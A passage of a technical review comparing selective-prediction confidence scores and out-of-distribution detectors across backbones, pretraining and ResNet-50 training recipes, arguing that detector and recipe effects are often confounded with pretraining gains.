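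Results at a much larger scale also give little support to the idea that more data is enough. Plex L, a modified ViT designed partly for reliable uncertainty estimates, was pretrained on 4 billion images and has an AUROC of 87.7%. ViT-L/16-384 reached 88.5% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a dataset nearly 300 times smaller. Seventeen other ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K also beat Plex L, including two with only 22 and 36 million parameters. ViTs trained with the SAM optimizer and no pretraining were also very good at giving their mistakes lower confidence than their correct predictions.

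Galil and colleagues couldn't identify what the successful ViTs had in common. They ruled out pretraining, the optimizer and advanced augmentations. The only remaining candidate was batch size, and they doubted it could explain such large gaps.

CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels in proportion, may also explain why some training recipes were less successful. All four of the less successful recipes on their list used it, and none of the three successful ones did. Galil and colleagues dismissed advanced augmentations because the best models did without them, but we would expect the same pattern if CutMix were harmful. This is only a suspicion, because there are just seven recipes and they differ in many other ways.

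### Repairing a broken ranking

Some of the bad rankings were easy to improve. Galil and colleagues tuned each classifier's temperature on 5,000 images and tested it on the other 45,000. AUROC usually rose, and the worst classifiers became nearly as good as the mediocre ones. The classifiers that improved tended to have tuned temperatures below 1, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to their predictions had been too low.

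Cattelan and Silva investigated this in 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They called a confidence score broken if it made selective prediction much worse than the classifier's accuracy would suggest. Keeping each classifier fixed, they compared many scores computed from its logits. A simple one worked best:

score = z₁ / (|z₁|^p + |z₂|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p)

The score divides the largest logit by the p-norm of all the logits, which measures their overall size. The exponent p is tuned on held-out images. Adding a constant to every logit changes the score without changing any prediction, so it makes sense to first shift the logits to have a mean of zero.

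A larger p makes the denominator depend more on the largest logits. With a moderate p, the score is close to 1 if one logit is much larger than the others, and lower if another is nearly as large.

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes produces small logits. For one image, the top logit is 4 and the rest are about 0. For another, the top two are 5 and 4.9 and the rest are about 0. The top two classes are nearly tied for the second image, so a selector should prefer the prediction for the first.

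| Score | Clear winner (4, 0, 0, …) | Near tie (5, 4.9, 0, …) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| MSP with temperature 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| p-norm score with p = 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| RLog | 4 | 0.1 |

The small probabilities of the unlikely classes add up and distort plain MSP, as they do on CLIP without its usual multiplier. The other three scores rank the images correctly.

The p-norm score also corrects a fault that a single temperature can't. If a network produces logits twice as large for bright images as for dark ones, RLog and MSP will score the bright images higher, whichever temperature the researcher chooses. The p-norm score cancels the doubling because its numerator and denominator both double. But it also discards the size of the logits when that size helps predict whether the answer is right.

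Of the 84 classifiers, 58 could be improved in this way. For the other 26, MSP was already about as good as the alternatives.

Cattelan and Silva suspect that label smoothing and mixup cause the fault, since both discourage a network from being very confident, but they didn't prove it. Label smoothing alone is probably not enough to cause it, because Galil and colleagues list it for all three successful ViT recipes.

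### Accuracy after the repair

After Cattelan and Silva corrected the confidence scores, a classifier's selective performance depended almost entirely on its accuracy. The same tendency appeared in NAURC, so fewer mistakes alone don't explain it.

This helps explain why Galil and colleagues found almost no overall correlation. Their survey included both classifiers whose MSP worked well and accurate classifiers whose MSP was broken. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two surveys also used different metrics. If pretraining improves the ranking at all, it seems to do so mainly by making the classifier more accurate. I wouldn't rule out a separate benefit, since neither survey retrained the same network on different amounts of data with everything else fixed.

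If a training recipe has damaged MSP's ranking, part of a new selector's gain over MSP may come from repairing that damage, and the p-norm score might repair it just as well. The gain could then be larger on a pretrained model for reasons unrelated to the amount of data.

### Under distribution shift

A repair tuned on ordinary photographs might not help on altered ones. Cattelan and Silva checked this with a ResNet-50, tuning only on ordinary ImageNet images and testing on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2. For each shifted test set, they measured how many images the network could answer while matching its accuracy on the original images.

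The p-norm score allowed the ResNet-50 to answer more of the shifted images than MSP did, whether or not MSP's temperature was tuned. So the benefit doesn't require a large pretrained model, and it holds under at least these kinds of shift. Across the wider set of classifiers, the ranking got worse on shifted images, but roughly in line with the drop in accuracy.

Liang and colleagues addressed the same problem with scores that need no tuning. Besides RLog, they proposed a geometric margin. To compute it, they divide the gap between the top logit and each other logit by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the classifier's last layer, then take the smallest result. This is the image's distance, in feature space, from the nearest decision boundary. Classes with much larger weights than others can have logits that are far apart even when the image is close to the boundary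 between them, and the division corrects for this.

Both margins were more reliable than the usual softmax scores across a variety of datasets and classifiers, including under moderate shift. Testing several classifiers is particularly useful here, because a score that repairs one network's logits could easily have nothing to repair on the next. They also require no labelled images to compute, which makes them practical for models like CLIP whose training data isn't public. (Choosing the threshold still takes a small calibration set.)

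### Trained selectors that came with better classifiers

Earlier work had the same confound without web-scale pretraining. Researchers trained networks to abstain instead of adding a selector to a finished network. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) describes one such method, which adds an extra class for abstaining and uses the network's own predictions during training. On CIFAR-10, its error rate at 90% coverage was 1.93%, compared with 2.89% for MSP on an ordinary network.

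The new network was the better classifier even before it abstained on anything, with an error rate of 6.05% on all the images, against 6.79% for the ordinary network. This may explain some of its large apparent advantage as a selector. The table converts the percentages into numbers of mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

| Mistakes | Ordinary network with MSP | Self-adaptive training | Difference |
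|---|---|---|---|
| Among all images | 679 | 605 | 74 |
| Accepted at 95% coverage | 432 | 320 | 112 |
| Accepted at 90% coverage | 260 | 174 | 86 |

At 90% coverage, each selector rejects 1,000 images. The rejected images include 419 mistakes with MSP and 431 with the new selector. The new system makes 86 fewer mistakes on the images it accepts, 74 fewer because it classifies better and 12 fewer because of the selector. At 95% coverage, the difference is 112 mistakes, and the selector accounts for 38 of them.

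This split slightly understates the new selector's contribution, because mistakes are harder to find when there are fewer of them. The selector caught 71% of its network's mistakes at 90% coverage, while MSP caught 62%. Even so, the error rates at 90% coverage make the selector look far more important than it was. The results for the older methods came from earlier papers, so differences in how each group trained its network could also have contributed to the gap.

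A cleaner test is to keep the specially trained network and replace only its selection mechanism. Researchers later did this, ranking the images by the classifier's own scores instead. The results improved at every coverage and on every dataset they tried, with no extra computation. The special training had produced a better classifier, but the selection mechanism it was designed around made the results worse.

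They also found that a training penalty on uncertain predictions improved the results further. The penalty also changes the classifier, so its benefit shouldn't be counted as a gain from the selector either.

### What separates a selector from a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tried to split up everything that keeps a selector from a perfect ordering. The gap at each coverage is the difference between the accuracy of a perfect ordering and the accuracy the real system achieves. They bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

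1. Noise in the data, such as images whose right label is ambiguous.
2. Limits of the classifier, which may make more mistakes than the best possible one.
3. Ranking errors, where the selector accepts less reliable answers before more reliable ones.
4. Random variation from using a finite test set.
5. Practical problems, mainly imperfect optimisation and distribution shift.

A better backbone should mainly reduce the second term and a better selector the third, but the terms overlap, so they don't cleanly separate a backbone effect from a method gain. When MSP is the selector, a classifier with better probabilities also tends to rank its answers better, and Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that this makes it hard to assign credit. The sum is also only an upper bound, so the terms can add up to more than the gap.

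Their formula for the second term also needs correcting. For a classifier with classes 0 and 1, it averages the difference between the chance that the prediction is right and the chance that the true class is 1. This difference is zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even if that prediction is nearly always wrong, so the bound can fail. Replacing the difference with the classifier's extra error compared with the best possible classifier would fix the bound.

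### Why calibration doesn't close the gap

Many calibration methods apply an increasing function to the confidence scores. This can make the probabilities more realistic, but it leaves the ranking, and therefore the gap, unchanged.

Temperature is different because it acts on the logits. With only two classes, MSP is

1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

which always increases with the difference between the logits. The temperature T can't change the order, which is the same as RLog's. With more classes, the probability of the remaining ones also depends on T, and the order can change, as in the example with 1,000 classes.

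Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. Tuning the temperature improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly, and averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most.

This seems to contradict Galil and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling often improved the ranking substantially. The most likely explanation is that many of the public ImageNet classifiers were underconfident, which temperature scaling could correct, while these three networks weren't. The number of classes could also matter, since with a thousand classes the unlikely ones can distort MSP more.

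Part of averaging's success comes from a more accurate classifier rather than a better selector. Averaging usually raises accuracy, and the measure used here, the area of the gap over all coverages, depends on accuracy. For a selector that orders images at random, this area is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the classifier's error rate. The area is 0.18 at an error rate of 20% and 0.35 at 50%.

The same problem affects Rabanser and Papernot's results under distribution shift. They tested classifiers on blurred and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap grew as the shift became more severe, and they concluded that the classifiers were becoming confidently wrong. That may be true, but some of the growth would happen anyway because the error rate rises. A selector with an NAURC of 0.2 has a gap area of 0.036 at a 20% error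 rate and 0.069 at 50%, so the gap nearly doubles even though the ranking, as measured by NAURC, is no worse.

### Using a second pretrained model as the selector

Scores like MSP and RLog need a fixed list of classes. A captioning model has no such list, and its users may not have access to its internal probabilities. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, use a separate pretrained model to evaluate the first model's answer. They call this plug-and-play selective prediction, because the second model can check any other model without retraining either.

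In the simplest version, a CLIP-style model converts the image and the proposed caption into vectors and uses their cosine similarity as the confidence score. The idea is that two models with different encoders are unlikely to make the same mistake. On its own, this score was fairly weak. When Sarkar and colleagues compared images of human actions with their correct labels, the similarities varied much more within some classes than within others, so no single threshold suits all classes.

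Their improved version adds a memory of image-caption pairs. For a new image, one form of it works like this:

1. Find the most similar images in the memory.
2. Take a weighted average of the vectors for their captions, as an estimate of what the right caption's vector should be.
3. Compare the proposed caption with this estimate.
4. Adjust the result by comparing it with the scores of plausible but wrong captions.

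Averaging should reduce random variation. If the errors in the stored vectors were independent, an equal average of ten would have a tenth of the variance, though similar images probably share some errors. After the last step, an image no longer gets a high score just for resembling every caption. The p-norm score does roughly the same for classes.

Sarkar and colleagues found that the version with the memory and the adjustment outperformed the simple version and other selective prediction baselines on captioning, image-text matching and fine-grained classification. The comparison with the simple version is more useful for separating method from pretraining, because both versions can use the same CLIP-style model. The gain over the simple version comes from the memory and the adjustment, but the memory is itself extra data, which can be a general web collection such as CC-12M or a collection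 from the field where the system will be used.

A comparison with the captioning model's own confidence would be much harder to interpret, because the new selector adds a second pretrained model. Sarkar and colleagues applied their method to predictors ranging from small CLIP-style models to large vision-language models. This varies the model that gives the answers, but the selector's pretraining is in the model that checks them.

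An ordinary ResNet-50 can't replace the checking model, but researchers could run both versions of the selector with CLIP models trained on different web collections, keeping the predictor and the memory fixed. If the memory helped most with the weakest model, it would probably be compensating for poor vectors and could become less useful as checking models improve.

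## Whether the choice of detector still matters as backbones grow

As backbones grow, some detectors converge in performance, but broader comparisons show that others stay far apart. If a backbone separates unknown images from known ones clearly enough, almost any detector should be able to find the unknown ones, and a new detector's gain on a small network would disappear on a large one. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It compared a very simple detector with a much more elaborate one on the same frozen networks, and the gap between them nearly vanished as the networks grew.

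### A simple detector and an elaborate one

Neither detector needs class labels. The simple one is a version of the Mahalanobis distance with a single centre instead of one for each class:

score = (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new image's feature vector, and μ and S are the average and covariance of the features of all known training images. A high score means the image is unusually far from the centre.

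The elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, looks at how densely the known features are packed around the new image:

1. Add noise to the features of the known training images and train a small network, called a diffusion model, to remove it. This gives an estimate s(z) of how steeply, and in which direction, the logarithm of the density rises at z.
2. For a new image, compute T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) measures how sharply the log density curves downwards at z.
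3. Compare T(z) with its values on the training images, and flag the image if such a value is rare.

Averaged over the known data, ‖s‖² and κ are equal, and in practice known images tend to have similar values of T. Suppose the features had d independent dimensions, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Then s(z) would be −z and κ would be d, so T would be ‖z‖²/d, the Mahalanobis score divided by d. The two detectors therefore disagree mainly when the features form clusters or some other complicated shape.

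The hardest image tests used 200 ImageNet classes (ImageNet-200) as the known set and images from SSB-hard and NINCO as the unknowns. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the two unknown sets for three sizes of DINOv3.

| Backbone | Mahalanobis | ReSCOPED | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

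Going from the small backbone to the large one improved the Mahalanobis score by 0.180, about twice the largest gap between the detectors. Mahalanobis did better on the small model and ReSCOPED on the base model, so someone who tested only one of these would have chosen a detector that did worse on the other. On the large model, Mahalanobis is the obvious choice because it does as well as ReSCOPED without a second network.

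All three models learned from the same images, so the result concerns backbone size and doesn't show whether more pretraining data would also close the gap.

The gap between the detectors can also grow with the model. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and photographs of house numbers as the unknown one, both detectors did worse on the large model than on the small one. Mahalanobis fell from 0.997 to 0.983 and ReSCOPED from 0.994 to 0.969, so the gap grew from 0.003 to 0.014. This is a small difference in absolute terms, but on the large model ReSCOPED falls short of a perfect score by 0.031, nearly twice the 0.017 for Mahalanobis.

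Barkley and colleagues also tested language models. They used BERT, a small model from 2018, and models from the much newer Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and averaged the features over all the tokens in a text. In the CLINC150 test, the known texts are requests that a virtual assistant supports, and the unknown texts are requests that it doesn't. In the SST test, the known texts are sentences from film reviews, and the unknown texts come from other collections.

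| Backbone | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis already performed about equally well on the smallest Qwen3 model. On SST, the gap between them shrank from 0.175 to 0.058 to 0.002 as Qwen3 grew, but only because ReSCOPED, which had been doing badly, caught up. Mahalanobis did better on BERT than on any Qwen3 model, and the larger backbones did not improve on the best result from the small one.

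Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only two detectors and that other kinds may not converge in the same way.

### Twenty-one detectors on one hard test

The next table shows how much the choice of detector matters on Rozumnyi and colleagues' stray ImageNet images. For five of the eight backbones, it adds the second-best, median and worst of their 21 detectors to the best result given earlier.

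| Backbone | Best | Second | Median | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 96.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 67.8% | 67.9% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| EVA-02-L | 65.0% | 65.0% | 67.9% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2-g | 68.7% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 96.3% |
| DINOv3-7B | 64.4% | 67.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |

The best detector leads the second by 2.1 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B. Rozumnyi and colleagues call these leads marginal, which is fair, since with 655 images each figure has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points. But we can't learn much about whether the choice of detector matters from the gap between the top two. On the ResNet-50, both are versions of the Mahalanobis distance, so we'd expect them to score similarly.

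The gap between the best detector and the median one is more informative. It is 6.8 points on the ResNet-50, about 3 on EVA-02-L and DINOv2-g, and 11.0 on DINOv3-7B. DINOv3-7B has the largest gap in the table, but it is by far the largest of the eight backbones and should have had the smallest gap if larger backbones made detectors interchangeable.

MSP on DINOv3-7B performs only as well as the best detector on the ResNet-50. Replacing MSP with that detector on the ResNet-50 therefore helps as much as keeping MSP and switching to the much larger backbone.

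The standard Mahalanobis distance, with a centre for each class, even got slightly worse by this measure, rising from 91.0% on the ResNet-50 to 93.0% on DINOv3-7B, although its AUROC improved from 61.5% to 70.8%. This disagreement between measures may partly explain why the two papers give such different impressions, since Barkley and colleagues report their image results as AUROC.

The variance analysis described earlier gives a more complete answer. Applied to all 168 of the FPR95 figures, it splits the variation as follows.

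| Results included | Backbone | Detector | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 detectors and 8 backbones | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Without the two weakest detectors | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Also without the ResNet-50 | 36% | 33% | 32% |

The two weakest detectors, ASH and DICE, alter the network's activations or weights before computing a score, and they did badly on nearly every backbone. Without them, the backbone seems to matter more than three times as much as the detector. But much of the backbone's effect comes from the ResNet-50, which does far worse than the other seven. Among those seven, which all had extra pretraining, the backbone, the detector and their interaction each account for about a third of the variation. Noise of about two points per result is too small to explain most of the interaction.

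The split therefore depends heavily on which backbones and detectors the analysis includes. The last row seems the most relevant to choosing among modern systems, and in that row the best detector depends a lot on the backbone. For example, ViM, which measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data, ranks first of the 21 detectors on DINOv2-g but fifteenth on DINOv3-7B.

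Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested seven pairs of classifiers. Both classifiers in a pair shared an architecture, but only one was pretrained on ImageNet-21K. With the best detector for each classifier, the extra pretraining lowered FPR95 by 4.7 points on average, and by 1.3 to 10.7 points for individual pairs. This improvement is smaller than the difference between the best and median detectors on either the ResNet-50 or DINOv3-7B.

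### Choosing the names of unknown classes

Some detectors compare images with the names of possible unknown classes, so the list of names is part of the detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists using the same scoring formula.

One list contained the 5,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a database of English words, that were least similar to the names of the known classes. Another came from asking a language model for 20 categories that are easy to confuse with each known class, such as the Dutch shepherd for the German shepherd. The second list had about 19,600 names.

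On the stray ImageNet images, FPR95 averaged 74.6% over eight models with the WordNet list, 16 points worse than with the language model's list. The difference was smallest, at 6.8 points, on the weakest model, the original CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder, and was 22.2 points on MetaCLIP 2, a much larger model. A better model can apparently benefit more from a well-chosen list, so the choice of list mattered more here as the backbones improved.

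The best list also depends on the test set. When the unknown images were iNaturalist plants, FPR95 was 1.2% with the WordNet list and 40.4% with the language model's list. The language model's list consists of near misses, which help little with images that resemble none of the known classes. Combining the lists gave the best results on several test sets, including NINCO, where FPR95 was 40.7%, compared with 44.9% for WordNet alone and 50.4% for the language model's list alone. But on the plants, adding the language model's list to WordNet's raised FPR95 from 1.2% to 5.2%.

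### The kind of pretraining can decide which detector works

Backbones of the same size can also favour different detectors. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) tested 296 base-size Vision Transformers. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Others were pretrained on ImageNet-21K's labels or started from CLIP before final training on ImageNet-1K.

On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance worked best for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and the best of these models had an FPR95 below 30% with it. For models that started from CLIP, the Mahalanobis distance often had an FPR95 above 90%, and MaxLogit worked best. CLIP had seen far more images, but this didn't help a detector that relies on distances between features. Müller and Hein suspect that CLIP's training, which compares the directions of vectors, arranges the features in a way that doesn't suit such detectors.

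Small changes in the training recipe could matter just as much. Müller and Hein also used 17 sets of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, that any detector ought to reject. The next table compares two copies of one ViT-B/16 with the same ImageNet-21K pretraining, which differed only in their fine-tuning learning rate. The detector columns give FPR95.

| Learning rate | Accuracy | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, MaxLogit | Synthetic, Mahalanobis | Synthetic, MaxLogit |
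|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 31.9% | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.03 | 83.9% | 34.1% | 46.7% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

With the lower learning rate, Mahalanobis is at least as good as MaxLogit on both tests. With the higher one, it's still clearly better on NINCO but accepts almost half of the synthetic images. Accuracy barely changes between the two learning rates, so someone choosing a backbone by accuracy wouldn't notice the problem.

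### Correcting for the length of the features

A year later, Müller and Hein (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025) traced many of these failures to variation in the lengths of the feature vectors. If each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, as the Mahalanobis distance assumes, images in the same class would have features of similar length. On many backbones, the lengths vary far more than that, both within and between classes.

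For example, suppose every class centre has length 1 and the covariance is the identity matrix. A known image has a feature vector that points in the same direction as its class centre but has length 2.2, so its squared distance from the centre is 1.2², or 1.44. An unknown image has a feature vector that has length 0.3 and is at right angles to every centre, so its squared distance is 1 + 0.3², or 1.09. The detector therefore rejects the known image before the unknown one. This also helps explain the trouble with plain-coloured images, which often activate the network only weakly and so have short feature vectors.

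To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class centres and covariance, and they do the same to each new image's vector. In the example, the known image's squared distance falls to 0 and the unknown image's rises to 2.

On a SwinV2-B transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, this correction reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 backbones and five test sets, it reduced average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped on 41 of the 44 backbones. Two of the exceptions were ViTs whose feature lengths already varied about as little as the Gaussian model predicts.

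The third exception was a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, where the average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. A researcher who used only this network to check whether the gain depended on pretraining would have concluded that it did. That conclusion would have been wrong. Judging by their names, 18 of the 44 backbones trained only on ImageNet-1K, and the correction helped on the other 17. Even on this ResNet-50, it helped on NINCO, lowering FPR95 from 69.9% to 61.0%. (Results can also differ a lot between one ResNet-50 and another.)

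The 44 backbones include several sizes of the same architecture with similar pretraining, so they provide another test of whether detectors converge. The next table shows by how many points the correction reduced average FPR95.

| Family, from smaller to larger | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny, base, large | 3.9, 4.0, 9.0 |
| SwinV2 base, large | 14.9, 17.1 |
| DeiT3 small, base, large | 7.8, 7.3, 4.8 |
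| CLIP ViT base, large, huge | 15.1, 5.8, 5.1 |

All of these models trained on a larger part of ImageNet before a final round of training on ImageNet-1K. The gain shrinks as models get larger in the last two families, as Barkley and colleagues' work suggests it should, but grows in the first two.

The correction also changes the earlier conclusion about CLIP, at least for some models. On the base-size CLIP model in the table, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 43.2%, worse than MaxLogit's 37.2%, and the correction lowered it to 28.1%. So part of the apparent weakness of CLIP's features came from the detector. However, this model had extra training on ImageNet-12K between its CLIP and ImageNet-1K training. The CLIP models in Müller and Hein's earlier survey didn't, so the correction might not help them as much.

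### A test on industrial images

Most of these comparisons use ImageNet, which also influenced the design of many of the detectors. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides a check in a very different setting. It uses photographs of more than 3 million small objects falling through an industrial sorting machine. The objects belong to 444 classes, mostly foods, and each appears against a plain blue background.

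One study tested 22 detectors on two small networks trained from scratch, a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer. Averaged over four sorting tasks and four types of unknown image, GRAM did best, with an FPR95 of 14.0% (lower is better), compared with 62.3% for maximum softmax probability (MSP). GRAM records how features vary together at several layers and checks for departures from the patterns in the training images. Larger backbones, including CLIP, offered no clear advantage.

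The most useful results for our question come from a task with seven classes of almond products, because the ConvNeXt-P architecture appears both with and without pretraining. The table shows FPR95 averaged over three training runs. The unknown images are other foods from the same machine, so they weren't in any of the pretraining collections.

| Backbone | Pretraining | GRAM | ViM | Nearest neighbours | MSP |
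|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P | none | 35.0% | 84.1% | 61.8% | 83.5% |
| ConvNeXt-P | ImageNet-1K | 36.7% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 59.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-12K | 36.6% | 23.4% | 39.7% | 55.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21K | 33.1% | 57.3% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K | 35.0% | 53.0% | 49.4% | 80.4% |

Pretraining ConvNeXt-P on ImageNet-1K took ViM from 84.1% to 30.7%, and from last to first among these four detectors. It made almost no difference to GRAM, which stays between 33% and 37% on every backbone in the table. A paper that introduced ViM on the pretrained network would report a small gain over GRAM and a large one over the other two detectors, but if it used the same architecture without pretraining, ViM would seem not worth using.

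The choice of detector matters more on the larger of the two ViTs, which has about four times as many parameters. MSP does worse on it than on the smaller one, and the gap between GRAM and MSP grows from 38 to 45 points.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that feature-based detectors tended to do best on their images, while methods that adjust the network's activations tended to do best on ImageNet. They attribute this to their images' plain backgrounds and closely related classes, which produce tighter clusters of features. This seems plausible, but the networks they compared also differed between the two datasets.

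### When the detector stops mattering

The claim that the detector stops mattering could mean that two particular detectors give the same result, that searching for the best one gains nothing, or that any detector will do. Barkley and colleagues provide good evidence that their two detectors give the same result on DINOv3 large and Qwen3-4B. Evidence from the larger comparisons contradicts the claim that any detector will do.

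At least on ImageNet, searching for the best detector for each backbone gains little over a good default, though a poor default does much worse. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, always using the relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features would have given an average FPR95 of 70.3% over the eight backbones. (The relative version subtracts an image's distance from the overall centre of the training data.) Choosing the best of the 21 detectors separately for each backbone, after seeing the results, would have given 69.7%, and always using MSP would have given 78.4%.

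A default detector that works well on ImageNet may not work well elsewhere. The relative Mahalanobis distance, without normalisation, had an average FPR95 of 34.9% on the industrial images, two and a half times GRAM's. Neither comparison included both GRAM and the normalised version, so it would be worth testing the normalised version on the industrial images and GRAM on the stray ImageNet images.

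Detectors that tie on a large backbone may still have room to improve, because even the best may fall well short of the oracle that Li and colleagues used. They can tie by missing the same images. A tie justifies using the simpler detector on that backbone, for the kinds of unknown images in the test. Any other backbone needs a new comparison.

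## Why the choice of ResNet-50 checkpoint matters

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50. Both were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so either could serve as a control for web-scale pretraining. The newer set, v2, has a classification accuracy of 80.9%, against 76.2% for v1. But *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) reports that the AUROC of MaxLogit fell from 83.0% on v1 to 72.8% on v2. The AUROC of k-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) hardly changed, from 80.6% to 79.9%.

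A paper that proposed KNN as an improvement on MaxLogit would therefore report a loss of 2.4 points on v1 and a gain of 7.1 points on v2. The difference comes from the training recipe and not from web-scale pretraining, which neither network had. A control that removes only the web data would therefore not remove the recipe's effect.

### How one set of weights became the standard

Most research on OOD detection uses the v1 checkpoint, partly because of the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers from major conferences and found so many different pairings of known and unknown datasets that the results were hard to compare. Their benchmark fixed the datasets and used torchvision's ResNet-50, with an accuracy of 76.18%, as its main ImageNet-1K model, and its sample code names the v1 weights. Anyone can test a new detector on these weights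 with a few lines of code and compare it with the entries on a public leaderboard.

These were some of the AUROC results on that network in 2024:

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| MaxLogit | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| GRAM | 61.7% | 79.7% |

ASH and ReAct, which both alter the network's activations before computing a score, were the two best post-hoc methods on the ResNet-50. They did much worse on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. The transformers were about 5 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 but had no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspected that most detectors were tailored to convolutional networks.

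The training recipe may be another reason. The two transformers' accuracies, 81.14% and 81.59%, exactly match those of the torchvision weights that Xiong and colleagues class as v2, so the comparison probably changed the recipe as well as the architecture. When Xiong and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the ViT, without the newer augmentations, MaxLogit's average AUROC rose from 75.9% to about 86%, which is 3 points higher than on the v1 ResNet-50.

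OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results come from one set of weights per architecture. For ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18s with the same recipe, and the near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.04 points for MaxLogit, 0.19 for ASH and 0.98 for ReAct. Repeating the same recipe evidently changes little, so testing three copies of v1 would reveal little about how much the results depend on the recipe.

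### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. They collected 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints, all trained only on ImageNet-1K and none designed for OOD detection. Some came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Others were trained with various augmentations, with self-supervised learning and a classification layer added afterwards, or with newer recipes from the torchvision and timm libraries.

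Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight sets of unknown images. Five were OpenOOD's near and far sets. Two "extreme" sets contained handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the last contained synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. They retuned detectors with adjustable settings for every network, so default settings suited to v1 can't alone explain a bad result.

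Averaged over all the detectors, detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.19% and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that accuracy and −0.08 above it, so accuracy is almost useless for predicting detection in networks more accurate than the original. The improvement below 76.19% may not apply to ordinary networks, because most of the networks in that range had adversarial training, which reduces accuracy and narrows the gaps between logits.

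The next table compares five networks with nearly the same accuracy. FPR95 is the average over all detectors and test sets. (It presumably follows OpenOOD's definition, since Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's code.)

| Recipe | Accuracy | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 40.2% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 40.8% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 52.9% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4% | 63.4% |
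| timm A3 | 77.5% | 72.6% |

The 56 ResNet-50 checkpoints share the same architecture and training images, yet their FPR95 differs by up to 32 points. The checkpoint trained with the original recipe had an FPR95 of 42.1%, while torchvision v2, the most accurate checkpoint, had 62.9%.

Krumpl and colleagues also ran a variance analysis on the AUROC results.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
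| Type of unknown images | 34.22% |
| Interaction of model and detector | 21.05% |
| Model | 9.69% |
| Detector | 7.08% |
| Other interactions | 17.35% |
| Remainder | 10.62% |

The interaction between model and detector accounts for more of the variation than their separate effects combined, so a ranking of detectors averaged over all the recipes leaves out much of what someone with a particular network needs to know. The interaction grew to about a third of the variation when Krumpl and colleagues dropped the near-OOD sets, which are hard for almost every detector, and was smallest, at 16.5%, when they dropped the far-OOD sets.

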